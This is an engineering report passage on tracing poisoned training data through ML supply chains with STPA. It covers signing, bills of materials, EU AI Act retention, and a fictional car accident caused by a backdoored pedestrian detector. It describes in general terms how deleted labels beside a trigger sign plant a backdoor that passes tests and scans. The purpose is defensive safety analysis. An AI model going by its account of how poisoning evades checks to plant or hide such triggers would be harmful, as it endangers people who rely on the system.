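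A *case of* link connects a decision to a control action without marking the decision as unsafe. In March, nobody at the recording company knew whether the batch met the context of the unsafe control action (UCA). If investigators later find altered recordings in the batch, they can also link the decision to the UCA.

Besides its type and its two ends, every link needs four fields:

- *Version*: the exact version of the item at each end. For a file, this is its cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the contents that changes if anyone alters them. For a UCA or hazard, it is a revision number, because analysts reword these.
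- *Date*: when the event happened and, separately, when somebody recorded it. Without the second date, a link that somebody added after an accident looks the same as one from the time. An *installed in* link also needs the date of removal.
- *Owner*: the role responsible for keeping the link correct. A role is safer than a name, because the engineer may have left by November.
- *Evidence*: the document that supports the link, or the word "none". An unsupported link is still worth recording as long as nobody mistakes it for a confirmed one.

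### Two queries

Let *W* be the set of pairs (*a*, *b*) in which artefact *a* went into artefact *b*, directly or through any number of steps. For convenience, *W* also pairs every artefact with itself. Let *I*(*s*, *t*) be the set of artefacts installed in system *s* at time *t*. The deployed systems that depend on a batch *b* at time *t* are then

*Affected*(*b*, *t*) = {*s* : (*b*, *r*) ∈ *W* for some *r* ∈ *I*(*s*, *t*)}.

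Suppose the March batch went into one dataset, the dataset into one set of weights, and the weights into two releases, one of them compressed. If 40 aircraft have the full release and 12 have the compressed one, the query returns all 52. A search of the maintenance logs for the full release's fingerprint would find only 40, because the compressed file has a different fingerprint.

The second query runs the other way. The development decisions that could have shaped the behaviour of system *s* at time *t* are

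*Shaped*(*s*, *t*) = {*d* : *d* acted on some *a*, and (*a*, *r*) ∈ *W* for some *r* ∈ *I*(*s*, *t*)}.

The rule about dates applies here too, so investigators should leave out a review of the batch that took place after training.

This query finds only decisions that somebody made, so it would miss a test manager's failure to order a search for backdoors. To catch omissions, an investigator takes each artefact on the path, lists the control actions that the STPA constraints require for it, and crosses off those with a recorded decision. Each remaining action was either omitted or taken without being recorded. The investigator needs both records to draw up this list, which is probably the best reason to join them.

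The list of decisions will usually be long, but investigators can prioritize it by replaying the November sensor signals through an earlier release. If that release correctly outputs "landed", they should first examine the decisions that affected only the newer release. Discarding the others would be risky, because the earlier dataset may have contained some altered recordings but too few to create a backdoor.

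### What provenance tools supply

Provenance is a record of where an artefact came from and how it was made. Software engineers already have tools that produce such records, which can supply many of the *went into* links.

One way to record the trace is with the signed build record defined in SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification whose version 1.2 came out in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025). The specification was written for ordinary software, but the same kind of record can describe a training run. It would list the fingerprint of the finished weights, the training procedure and its settings, the platform that ran it, and the fingerprints of the input data.

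SLSA requires only a "best effort" to list a build's inputs, even at level 3, the highest level for builds, and start and finish times are optional. If the record omits a batch, the first query misses every aircraft that depends on it, and without the times nobody can check the order of events. A build's level doesn't cover its inputs, so a training run could reach level 3 with recordings that nobody had examined. A part of the specification that deals with such dependencies is still in development.

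Model signing applies to the finished model. The producer computes a fingerprint for each file, lists the fingerprints in a manifest and signs the manifest. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced free software for this in April 2025. In March, NVIDIA had begun signing every model it published in its own catalogue.

The manifest covers configuration files as well as weights, which helps against an attacker who alters only those files. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends signing a model at the end of training and again at publication, because an insider could tamper with it in between. The producer can also sign claims about how it made the model or how the model scored on a test.

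A bill of materials is an inventory of what a product contains. In SLSA's analogy, it is like the ingredient label on food, and SLSA's own rules are like the hygiene standards that make the label believable. CycloneDX, a common format for these inventories, covers machine-learning models. Ecma International made version 1.7 an international standard in December 2025 (*CycloneDX Bill of materials specification*, 2025).

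OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, explains how to list a model's datasets, their sources and the steps that prepared them. The guide identifies a model's version by a code from the repository, since many models have no version number. Each compressed variant can have its own entry, which would help investigators find the 12 aircraft in the example. The entry for the language model Qwen-7B names Alibaba Cloud as the manufacturer and Hugging Face, which hosts the files, as the supplier. An investigator with a question about the training data would need to ask the manufacturer.

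In May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published minimum elements for these AI inventories, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* describes as seven clusters of information. The elements are voluntary, but Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that following them could help companies comply with parts of the EU AI Act.

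None of these records cover the model's installation in a particular aircraft. Sharif has proposed signed records that would trace a model from its training data through its weights to each deployed copy and each output. The proposal is an individual draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, not a standard, so for now the *installed in* links have to come from maintenance logs.

### A valid signature on a poisoned model

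Suppose every company in the braking example uses all of these tools. The recording company signs the March batch because its engineer accepted it in good faith. The training company signs a build record that correctly lists the batch, then signs the weights. The brake manufacturer checks every signature before installation and finds them all valid, but the aircraft still doesn't brake in November.

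A valid signature shows who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since. CoSAI acknowledges that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance or robustness, which depend on the training process and data. With the signatures, the investigators could still largely rule out that someone replaced the weights after approval, and they would know which companies had handled the data.

A signed record showing that a company trained a model on unchecked recordings could be the best evidence against that company, so CoSAI goes too far in claiming that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability".

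### Where the trace breaks

The training company may combine hundreds of batches into one file, shuffle the recordings and remove duplicates. Nobody can tell from the merged file's fingerprint what went into it, so the company needs to save a list of the batches before merging and attach a batch number to every recording. When it removes a duplicate, it should keep both batch numbers on the remaining copy. Otherwise a recording that arrived in both January and March could appear to come from January alone.

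Fine-tuning produces new weights with a new fingerprint, which doesn't identify the original model. The new model can be traced to the original only if the person who did the fine-tuning records the link. CoSAI treats that person as a new producer, who should sign the new model and pass on the earlier claims. It also expects some original models to lack detailed records, so users can verify only part of the history in those cases.

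The first query can be misleading if the history is incomplete, because it returns an empty list both when no aircraft depends on the batch and when somebody forgot to record a link. The query should therefore also report every installed model whose history stops at an artefact of unknown origin, with a result such as "No aircraft found, and 12 with incomplete records".

An outside data supplier may refuse to reveal its sources or customers. It can still keep the detailed links, give the manufacturer the fingerprints of the batches, and agree by contract to answer queries about them. A dishonest supplier could sign false records. In CoSAI's scheme, customers stop trusting a producer after discovering a false claim, but a dormant backdoor may delay that discovery until after an accident.

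Companies may delete logs to save on storage costs or to comply with data protection law, which can require them to delete personal records such as patients' glucose readings. Many also clear old logs automatically. If the company that recorded the March acceptance cleared its logs every six months, that record would be gone by November.

### How long must the records last?

Under Article 18 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must keep its technical documentation for ten years after the system is placed on the market or put into service. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers must keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The Act largely leaves airliners to aviation law, so the braking example is used here only to compare lengths of time.

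The six-month minimum for keeping logs is long enough to investigate a promptly reported landing, but too short to find earlier activations of the backdoor that did no harm. If a classifier's answers are logged for a year before Autobrake starts using them, half of that year's logs could be gone by then, including the only signs of the backdoor.

Ten years is much better but may still be too short. If a trigger takes 27 years on average to occur by chance, there is about a 69% chance that it first occurs after the ten years have ended. The technical documentation must describe the training data, including where the data came from and how they were labelled, but Article 18 does not explicitly require the provider to keep the actual data. The description of the March batch might read only "recordings of landings, labelled by the supplier".

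These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to systems that the Act lists by their use, such as tools for screening job applicants, and the later one to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Until then, a company's retention periods depend on other laws, its contracts and its own policy.

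A manufacturer can use the first query to set a retention period that fits the risk. It would keep a batch's records until the last system that depends on the batch has left service, then for a few more years in case someone reopens an accident investigation. Fingerprints take up almost no space, so there is little reason to delete them. The recordings are far larger, but the manufacturer has to keep them too, because an investigator looking for a faint vibration can't find it in a fingerprint.

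## What does a complete chain look like for one poisoned batch of training data?

This report has used the touchdown classifier to illustrate the method one piece at a time. This section puts the pieces together in a fictional car accident, in which the companies, people, dates and test results are also invented.

A manufacturer sells a car with an emergency braking system that should stop it before it hits a pedestrian. A radar measures the distance to whatever is ahead, and a trained model, the detector, uses camera images to identify whether it is a pedestrian. The manufacturer trains the detector on 2,000,000 labelled images, including a batch of 20,000 from an outside supplier. In 200 of the batch's images (1% of the batch and 0.01% of the whole set), a person is standing beside a blue sign for a walking route, and an attacker has deleted the label that marks the person as a pedestrian.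 No other training image shows the sign, so the detector learns to treat people beside it as background.

The manufacturer accepts the batch in March and releases the detector in June. In November, the sign appears on a road where one of the cars is driving.

Such attacks are possible. *DETOUR* (2026), which presents a backdoor attack on object detectors, describes earlier attacks in which a trigger makes an object disappear from the detector's output. The example assumes that 200 images are enough, but this depends on the detector and its training.

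### How the car decides to brake

The invented system works like SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian braking system that its developers run only in a simulator. According to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), the radar software first calculates how long the car would take to hit the object if neither changed speed or direction. If that time is less than 4 seconds, the software sends the latest camera image to the detector. If the detector reports a pedestrian, a second model checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a set of rules checks whether the result is physically plausible. The car brakes only if both checks pass.

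The later checks guard against "ghost braking" (braking for a pedestrian who is not there) and run only when the detector finds a pedestrian. If it finds none, nothing else examines the image, so an attacker who wants to hide pedestrians has to defeat only the detector. SMIRK's developers gave security a low priority because the safety standard they followed does not cover it.

### The loss, the hazard and the control structures

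The loss and the hazard are:

- **L-1:** A pedestrian dies or is injured.
- **H-1:** The car does not keep a safe distance from a pedestrian ahead [L-1].

The table lists the controllers in both structures.

| Structure | Controller | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Labelling manager, at the supplier | Sets the labelling rules; approves finished labels | Spot checks of the labels |
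| Development | Data manager, at the manufacturer | Accepts or rejects a batch | A delivery note; a random sample of 100 labelled images |
| Development | Release manager, at the manufacturer | Orders tests; approves or rejects a model | Test reports |
| Operations | Update manager, at the manufacturer | Orders the cars to install a model | Installation logs; fault reports |
| Operations | Driver | Brakes and steers | The view of the road; warnings |
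| Operations | Braking controller | Sends warnings and the brake command | Radar readings; the detector's answer; wheel speed |

Training starts automatically each April and uses every batch the data manager has accepted. The data manager is therefore the last person to decide anything about the images before the model is trained.

The bottom level of the operations structure contains the brakes, the car and the road ahead. If the structure ended at the brakes, an analyst could not include the blue sign in it. *Identifying Effective STPA Control Structures to Characterize SOTIF Areas 1,2,3, and 4* (Yang, Di and colleagues) also puts the driving environment inside the controlled process, and includes signs in that environment.

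In June, a file called Weights 4 passes from development to the cars. The handover relation contains the pair (Weights 4, braking controller).

### Three unsafe control actions

| | Controller | Type | Control action | Context | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCA-1 | The data manager | provides | acceptance of a batch | when pedestrians in its images have no label | H-1 |
| UCA-2 | The release manager | provides | approval of a model | when the model ignores pedestrians beside a particular sign | H-1 |
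| UCA-3 | The braking controller | does not provide | the brake command | when the car is less than 4 seconds from hitting a pedestrian | H-1 |

All three unsafe control actions (UCAs) link directly to H-1, because one manufacturer employs both managers and builds the car. The link from UCA-1 needs a comment explaining that a detector trained on unlabelled pedestrians may fail to report real ones. SMIRK's developers recorded a similar connection in a table that matches data requirements to safety requirements. One entry links the requirement that every pedestrian be labelled correctly to the requirement that the detector identify pedestrians.

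UCA-3 does not mention the sign, so it covers every reason for a missed pedestrian. *Safety and Security Analysis of AEB for L4 Autonomous Vehicle Using STPA* (Sharma, Flores and colleagues, 2019) includes a similar UCA, in which a driverless car gives no braking command although a collision is imminent. The paper lists an image-processing fault as a possible cause but does not trace such a fault back to training. It also assumes that all components work correctly because somebody has checked their quality. The poisoned detector passed its tests, so it would have appeared to meet that assumption.

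### From March to November

The full loss scenario compares what the responsible controller believed at each step (or, for the braking controller, what its process model contained) with what was true.

| Date | Event | What the responsible controller believed | What was true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | An attacker uses a labeller's account to delete 200 labels | Labelling manager: the labels were final and correct | Somebody had changed them after the last spot check |
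| 12 March | The data manager accepts Batch 31 | Data manager: the labels were good, because the sample contained no errors | 200 pedestrians had no label |
| 20 April | The training software produces Weights 4 | Data manager: the training set contained only good batches | The sign appeared 200 times, always beside an unlabelled person |
| 28 May | The detector passes its tests | Release manager: the tests covered the roads that customers use | No test image showed the sign |
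| 9 June | The release manager approves Weights 4 | Release manager: the detector missed about 3% of pedestrians in any setting | It missed every pedestrian beside the sign |
| 20 June | The update manager orders the cars to install Weights 4 | Update manager: the file was the approved one, and it was safe | It was the approved one, but it was not safe |
| July to October | The cars drive without incident | Update manager: the lack of reports showed that the detector worked | No car had passed the sign |
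| 4 November | A council puts up the sign on a country road | Update manager: nothing relevant had changed on the roads | The trigger was in place |
| 18 November, 16:40 | A person steps into the road beside the sign, 4 seconds ahead of a car | Braking controller: the object was not a pedestrian | It was a pedestrian |
| 2.5 seconds later | The driver looks up and brakes too late | Driver, until then: the road was clear, because the car had given no warning | A pedestrian was 21 metres ahead |

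The data manager was somewhat unlucky. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a random sample of 100 images has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing none of them. But finding one missing label might not have helped, because it would have looked like an ordinary mistake.

The release manager had even less chance of noticing the problem. SMIRK's requirements allow the detector to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and the invented detector missed only 3%. If one test image in 1,000 had shown a pedestrian beside the sign, and the detector had missed every one of those pedestrians, its overall miss rate would have risen to about 3.1%, still well below the limit. SMIRK's own tests could not have included the sign, because the driving conditions specified for SMIRK allow no object except a single pedestrian.

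An official test would not have caught the problem either. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires a car to brake for a pedestrian dummy and avoid hitting it at speeds between 10 and 73 km/h. However, the test track must have no stationary objects within 7.4 metres of either side of the car's path, except those the test specifies, so the test does not include a dummy beside a roadside sign. The standard applies to most cars built from September 2029, and the US road safety regulator proposed in November 2026 to postpone it until September 2031, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. A manufacturer that ran the test early could truthfully report that the poisoned detector had passed.

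At 50 km/h, a car 4 seconds from the pedestrian is 56 metres away, and hard braking (8 m/s²) would stop it in about 12 metres. The warning relies on the same detector as the automatic brakes, so it never sounds. The detector examines ten images a second and misses the pedestrian in about 25 of them before the driver looks up. By then 21 metres remain. The car travels 14 of them while the driver reacts, brakes over the last 7, and hits the pedestrian at about 33 km/h.

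### The trace links

The table uses the six link types from the schema. Names such as "Batch 31" and "Weights 4" stand for exact versions, each with its own fingerprint. "Acceptance", "approval" and "installation order" are the decisions made on 12 March, 9 June and 20 June.

| No. | From | Link | To | Date | Owner | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scenario 1: somebody deletes labels at the supplier | leads to | UCA-1 | 2 December | Safety analyst | Written reasoning |
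| 2 | UCA-1 | leads to | Scenario 2: the tests do not reveal what the model ignores | 2 December | Safety analyst | Written reasoning |
| 3 | Scenario 2 | leads to | UCA-2 | 2 December | Safety analyst | Written reasoning |
| 4 | UCA-2 | leads to | Scenario 3: the detector reports no pedestrian | 2 December | Safety analyst | Written reasoning |
| 5 | Scenario 3 | leads to | UCA-3 | 15 January | Safety analyst | Written reasoning |
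| 6 | UCA-3 | leads to | H-1 | 15 January | Safety analyst | Written reasoning |
| 7 | H-1 | leads to | L-1 | 15 January | Safety analyst | Written reasoning |
| 8 | Label file 77 | went into | Batch 31 | 10 March | Labelling manager | Supplier's edit log |
| 9 | Acceptance | case of | "Accept a batch" | 12 March | Data manager | Work procedure |
| 10 | Acceptance | acted on | Batch 31 | 12 March | Data manager | Signed form |
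| 11 | Batch 31 | went into | Dataset 9 | 1 April | Data manager | List of merged batches |
| 12 | Dataset 9 | went into | Weights 4 | 20 April | Data manager | Signed training record |
| 13 | Approval | case of | "Approve a model" | 9 June | Release manager | Work procedure |
| 14 | Approval | acted on | Weights 4 | 9 June | Release manager | Signed approval |
| 15 | Installation order | case of | "Install a model" | 20 June | Update manager | Work procedure |
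| 16 | Installation order | acted on | Weights 4 | 20 June | Update manager | Signed order |
| 17 | Weights 4 | installed in | The car's braking computer | 23 June | Update manager | Fingerprint calculated by the car |
| 18 | The car's braking computer | serves as | The braking controller | 23 June | Update manager | Configuration record |
| 19 | Acceptance | case of | UCA-1 | 9 December | Investigator | Corrected labels |
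| 20 | Approval | case of | UCA-2 | 9 December | Investigator | New tests with the sign |

In January, the manufacturer's analysts examined only the car, which gave them links 5 to 7. They added links 1 to 4 in December, after the accident. Links 8 to 18 come from engineering records made at the time of the events. Without those records, the investigators would have had to reconstruct the history from memory.

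The investigators start with the car and follow links 17, 12 and 11 back to the training data. If every batch was the same size, Dataset 9 contains 100 batches, each with a valid path to the accident. To narrow the list, the investigators search the training images for the blue sign seen at the accident scene. They find 200 images with the sign, all in Batch 31 and all with an unlabelled person. They then follow the links forward from Batch 31 to find every other car with the same weights.

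### If the labels are wrong by accident

Suppose nobody attacked the supplier. The walking-route sign shows a hiker, and the supplier doesn't want printed figures labeled as pedestrians. It tries out a new filter that deletes any pedestrian label overlapping this kind of sign. The filter deletes the labels on the printed hikers, but also the labels on 200 real people standing in front of the signs.

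The images, the missing labels and the resulting detector are the same as before. The three UCAs are also unchanged, because none of them mentions an attacker. Among the links, only Scenario 1 and the contents of the edit log differ. The log shows that the supplier's software, rather than a labeller's account, deleted the labels. This fits Leveson and Thomas's advice to deal with adversaries only in the loss scenarios.

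The investigators still need to know whether the batch was poisoned by accident or in an attack, because that determines where else to look. After an accident, they check every batch that went through the filter. After an attack, they check everything the intruder could reach, and they can't assume the intruder used the same method twice.

### If somebody swaps the weights

In the other variant, every label is correct and Weights 4 is sound. On 15 June, after the approval, an attacker breaks into the update server and replaces the Weights 4 file with Weights X, which ignores pedestrians beside the sign. The update manager orders the cars to install Weights 4, but they install Weights X. The acceptance, the approval and the installation order were all safe decisions. This is the other kind of loss scenario because the cars carried out the installation order incorrectly.

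| Links | Labels wrong by accident | Weights swapped after approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scenario 1 becomes "a filter deletes labels at the supplier" | Removed |
| 2 to 4 | No change | Removed; a new Scenario 4, "the cars receive a file that nobody approved", leads to Scenario 3 |
| 5 to 7 | No change | No change |
| 8 | Same link, but the log names the filter | Still true, but no longer connected to the car |
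| 9 to 16 | No change | Still true, but no longer connected to the car |
| 17 | No change | Weights X, not Weights 4, is installed in the car |
| 18 | No change | No change |
| 19 and 20 | No change | Removed |

In this variant, the investigation depends on how link 17 is recorded. If the car calculates the fingerprint of the file it is running, the investigators see at once that nobody approved that file. They also find that its history is missing, because no *went into* link leads to Weights X. But if the update server only logs "Weights 4 installed", the records look like those of a correct installation. The investigators might then spend weeks examining the training data and suspect a data manager who did nothing wrong.

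### Where could someone cut the chain?

The manufacturer can derive a constraint at any point in the chain where it or its supplier controls what happens next. This excludes the council's decision to put up the sign, because a carmaker cannot forbid new road signs, so five points remain.

| Point | Constraint | Evidence that it holds | Versions it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | The supplier must not deliver labels that differ from those it checked | The label file has the same fingerprint after the last check and at delivery | Poisoned batch |
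| Acceptance | The data manager must not accept a batch until a second source has confirmed its pedestrian labels | The check finds labels that the manufacturer removed on purpose | Poisoned batch, accident |
| Approval | The release manager must not approve a model until tests have shown it pedestrians beside every kind of roadside object in the training images | A separate miss rate for each kind of object | Poisoned batch, accident |
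| Installation | A car must not run a model whose fingerprint differs from the approved one | Test cars refuse an altered file; customers' cars report their fingerprints | Swapped weights |
| Braking | The car must brake for a solid object in its path when a collision is 1.5 seconds away, whatever the detector reports | Track tests with the detector's answer fixed at "no pedestrian" | All three |

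**Acceptance.** The previous year's detector is a cheap second source because it wasn't trained on Batch 31. If it misses 3% of pedestrians, it will find about 194 of the 200 unlabelled people. It will also report some pedestrians who aren't there, but SMIRK's requirements allow at most one such error per 1,000 images, or 20 in a batch of 20,000. A reviewer could therefore check every unlabelled person it reports, and it would be hard to overlook 194 people beside the same blue sign. The check would fail if an earlier poisoned batch had made the old detector ignore the same people.

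The manufacturer also needs to know how many errors the check missed. When SMIRK's developers inspected their requirements documents, they estimated the remaining work with a method called capture-recapture, which the manufacturer could also apply to labels. Suppose one reviewer finds 120 missing labels, another finds 100, and 80 are on both lists. The estimated total is 120 × 100 / 80 = 150. Together the reviewers found 140 different ones, so about 10 remain. This assumes that the reviewers find errors independently. If an attacker chose images in which the person is hard to see, both reviewers would miss many of the same errors, and the estimate would be too low.

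This check misses some attacks. *DETOUR* mentions an attack on object detectors that keeps the labels consistent with the images. The context in UCA-1 would not hold for that attack, so the analysis would need another UCA for the data manager that covers altered images.

**Approval.** Testing pedestrian detection beside each kind of roadside object separately takes few images compared with the training set. An unpoisoned detector with a 3% miss rate has less than a 1 in 3,000 chance of missing five or more of 20 pedestrians. The poisoned detector would miss all 20 beside the blue sign. For 500 kinds of object, at 20 images each, the manufacturer would need 10,000 test images.

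These tests work only if the trigger is visible in the test images. *FIGhost* (2025) describes an attack on traffic-sign recognition that uses fluorescent ink, so the attacker can control when the trigger takes effect. Ordinary photographs of the sign might not activate the backdoor. Several possible defences were ineffective against the attack in the same study. A clean result from a backdoor scan is therefore weak evidence for approving a model.

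The last constraint, on braking, has the widest coverage because it does not depend on the detector. At 50 km/h, the car would start braking 21 metres from the pedestrian and stop with almost 9 metres to spare, ignoring small delays. The track test fixes the detector's output at "no pedestrian", so it covers every cause of a missed pedestrian, including causes nobody has thought of.

But a car that brakes for any solid object will sometimes brake when it shouldn't. SMIRK's developers judged a missed pedestrian to be the more severe hazard, but noted that the driver can still brake. They saw no chance for the driver to counteract ghost braking, which can also be fatal. The US standard includes a test for false activation, in which a car drives towards a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks and must not automatically brake by more than a small amount. Such a plate may easily register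 on radar as an obstacle, so the manufacturer has to run this test as well as the one with the dummy. If the car stops for both, the new rule has replaced missed pedestrians with ghost braking.

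## How does evidence from the field reach the people who can act on it?

In the fictional car accident, the update manager took four months without fault reports as evidence that the detector worked, but no car had yet passed the blue sign. A brake controller receives wheel speeds within a fraction of a second, while evidence from the road can take months to reach the people who chose the training data. By then they may be working on a different model.

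Feedback can also reach people who could act on it and still change nothing. Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, describes such a case in Walkerton, an Ontario town of 4,600, where a 1998 inspection found *E. coli* in the treated water with increasing frequency. The commissioners of the local water utility accepted its manager's promise to fix the problems. The mayor assumed the utility would deal with them, and the public health inspector filed the report, assuming the environment ministry would. The ministry was short of staff and never scheduled a second inspection. In May 2000, contaminated water made 2,300 people ill, and seven died.

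### When one part changes and the others do not

This kind of decay is another case of asynchronous evolution, the problem behind the mismatched military radios in 1994. Asynchronous evolution occurs when somebody deliberately changes one part of a system without checking how the change affects the rest, or when one part slowly deteriorates while everyone else goes on relying on it. The Ariane 5 rocket flew a different trajectory from the Ariane 4 but kept the same inertial reference software. In 1998, controllers lost contact with the SOHO spacecraft partly because nobody had told the operators that a gyroscope procedure had changed.

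Walkerton had several such mismatches, and the most relevant here concerns what happened to bad test results. Government laboratories had followed a guideline to report such results to the ministry and the local medical officer. In 1996 the province closed those laboratories and left testing to private companies, but did not turn the guideline into law. The company that tested Walkerton's water in May 2000 had never heard of the guideline and considered its results confidential to the client.

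In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani and colleagues found a similar pattern in their three AI case studies. They describe loss scenarios in which retraining, updates or wider use outpace the existing safeguards, and they call this class unique to AI. That claim seems too strong, given the Ariane 5 failure. AI may differ in that a team that retrains a model may not know which of its behaviours have changed, whereas engineers who alter a rocket's trajectory know what they have altered. Three case studies also can't show how common the problem is.

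### How delay lets exposure grow

System dynamics models how quantities build up and drain away over time and how they affect one another through feedback loops. A reinforcing loop amplifies a change, and a balancing loop counteracts it. In Leveson's model of Ontario's water safety, budget pressure reduces government oversight, which eventually causes more accidents. This is a balancing loop, because the accidents create public pressure to restore oversight. But the accidents come long after the cuts, and until then their absence makes the remaining oversight look unnecessary, so the government cuts more. A carmaker could make the same mistake by reducing its tests after a few months without accidents.

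A simple model shows what the delay costs. Suppose a carmaker installs a poisoned model in *a* cars a week, stops after *T* weeks, and from then on replaces it each week in a fraction *f* of the cars that still have it. The exposure *E*, measured in car-weeks, is roughly

*E* = *aT*²/2 + *aT*/*f*

The first term covers the weeks before the carmaker stops, and the second covers the clean-up. The table takes *a* to be 1,000.

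| Weeks before the carmaker stops | Share of remaining cars fixed each week | Exposure in car-weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | One quarter | 90,000 |
| 20 | One quarter | 280,000 |
| 20 | One half | 240,000 |

Doubling the delay roughly triples the exposure, because the fleet grows while nobody knows about the problem. Doubling the speed of the clean-up after a 20-week delay reduces the exposure by only a seventh. With these numbers, spending money to learn of the problem sooner would reduce exposure more than spending it on faster updates.

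Exposure does not always lead to harm, since a car that never meets the trigger brakes normally. The model also can't predict when the trigger will appear. System dynamics tools treat every variable as continuous, which Leveson considers their most serious limitation, but a council putting up a sign is a discrete event that happens on a particular day.

Dormant faults can also go unnoticed because they have not yet caused harm. In Leveson's model, people with stomach trouble suspect the water and boil it, which slows the spread of infection. But a driver who brakes in time for a pedestrian may never learn that the car failed to detect them. Unless the car records the near miss, the manufacturer gets no feedback from it.

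### From assumptions to indicators

A manufacturer can shorten the delay by looking for evidence that appears before an accident. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson adapts a planning method that the research organisation RAND developed for the US Army in the late 1980s. Designers write down the assumptions that safety depends on, then choose leading indicators, which are warning signs that an assumption is false, weak or about to change. The assumptions may concern the designers' original models, how people build and operate the system, or later changes to the system and its surroundings.

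Leveson's main example is TCAS, a system that warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and tells them how to avoid it. Its designers assumed that traffic would not exceed 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile for about 20 years after 1990. Many of the system's calculations depend on that figure, so somebody has to monitor traffic density. The designers also assumed that two air traffic controllers would be on duty and that airlines would train pilots to obey TCAS if a controller contradicted it. When two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, neither assumption had been true for some time at the control centre and airline involved. Checking either one could have given a warning.

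The handbook calls for four entries per indicator: the assumption, how to check it, when to check it, and what to do if the assumption fails. For the pedestrian detector, the entries might look like this.

| Assumption | How to check it | When | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector notices the pedestrians that drivers notice | Find cases in which the driver braked hard and the detector reported nothing | Weekly | Examine the images from each case |
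| The tests include the roadside objects that customers pass | Compare the test images with images from customers' cars | Monthly | Test the detector beside the missing objects |
| The supplier labels images as it did when the manufacturer approved it | Have a second source label a sample | Whenever the supplier changes its staff or software | Stop accepting batches |
| Fault reports reach the release manager | Send a trial report from a dealer | Every three months | Repair the reporting channel |

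The third row depends on a signpost, the handbook's term for an event that prompts a check. Signposts reduce the work because many assumptions can fail only after a particular kind of change. The first row is probably the most useful for detecting a backdoor, since it would pick up a missed pedestrian whatever the cause, but only after the trigger has occurred at least once.

An indicator does not help if people explain it away. In the 1970s, a chemical company decided that a certain catalyst was inert. Its composition later changed, and it was involved in two explosions at the company's plants. The engineers who designed the next plant still treated it as inert, and that plant also had a serious accident. Leveson attributes such behaviour partly to defensive avoidance, the tendency to play down a warning that is stressful or conflicts with other goals. The handbook recommends writing the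 response in advance and, where necessary, giving the monitoring to people outside the project.

### Reopening the analysis

An incident may also show that the hazard analysis is out of date. In the MIT doctoral thesis *Active STPA*, Silva Castilho (2019) proposes comparing operational events, drawn from recorded flight data and voluntary reports, with the existing STPA hazard analysis. Where the two differ, analysts re-examine their assumptions about people's behaviour and the environment, then add new defences.

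Kusumoto and Lahoz (2024), in *Using Active STPA in Cybersecurity Data Analysis*, adapt this to protecting test data at aerospace research organisations. After an incident, the security team inspects the STPA, works out which assumptions failed and why, checks whether the contingency measures worked, and updates the analysis. One of the unsafe control actions (UCAs) they identify is the team analysing a threat long after the incident. They also suggest using machine learning to pick out events that deserve attention, such as repeated failed logins from a computer where antivirus software has found malware. In their slides, they propose this approach but report no trial of it.

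The method may have a gap when applied to the pedestrian detector. Suppose a car's detector misses a person beside the blue sign in early November and the driver stops in time. The analysts open the January STPA, which covers only the car, and find a scenario in which the detector reports no pedestrian. The event matches the scenario, so they see no discrepancy and no reason to reopen anything. They also need to compare the event with the assumptions behind the scenario. The release manager had assumed that the detector missed about 3% of pedestrians in any setting, and a few misses beside the same sign would contradict that.

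### Feeding hazards back into training

With a learned model, the response to a hazard can include further training, and *RL-STPA* (2026) makes this part of its method. Senczyszyn and colleagues trained a simulated delivery drone by reinforcement learning, then tested how well it avoided obstacles in increasingly strong wind. It succeeded every time in still air, in 55% of flights at 9 metres per second, and in 40% at 18. They concluded it was safe to use in wind of up to 4.5 metres per second, where it had succeeded 95% of the time.

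That conclusion is more favourable than the evidence supports. The drone succeeded in all 20 still-air flights, but that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14% at 95% confidence. Even in those flights, the drone sometimes came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres, which is one of the hazards the researchers listed.

The researchers then added a training stage of 3 million time steps at each wind level and changed the reward function to penalise flying too close to obstacles. They do not report whether the retrained drone did better. The hazards came from a simulator, not from customers, so the study leaves out the slowest part of the loop.

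Retraining works best for a weakness that engineers understand, such as too little training in wind. It is riskier when they know only that the model failed. If the carmaker adds correctly labelled images of the blue sign but leaves Batch 31 in the dataset, the next detector learns from contradictory examples. That detector may pass a test beside the sign while keeping other behaviour that the attacker planted. The release manager also has to approve each retrained model as a new artefact.

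### Working back from an accident

After an accident, investigators can use CAST (Causal Analysis based on STAMP), which is based on the same theory as STPA. Leveson's 2012 book *Engineering a Safer World* divides it into nine steps, though investigators don't have to follow them strictly in order. They identify the hazard and the safety constraints that should have prevented it, draw the control structure as it was at the time, and list the events. They ask why the physical process's safeguards failed, then move up the control structure one level at a time, asking why each controller allowed the problem below it. The last steps cover coordination between controllers, changes over time, and recommendations.

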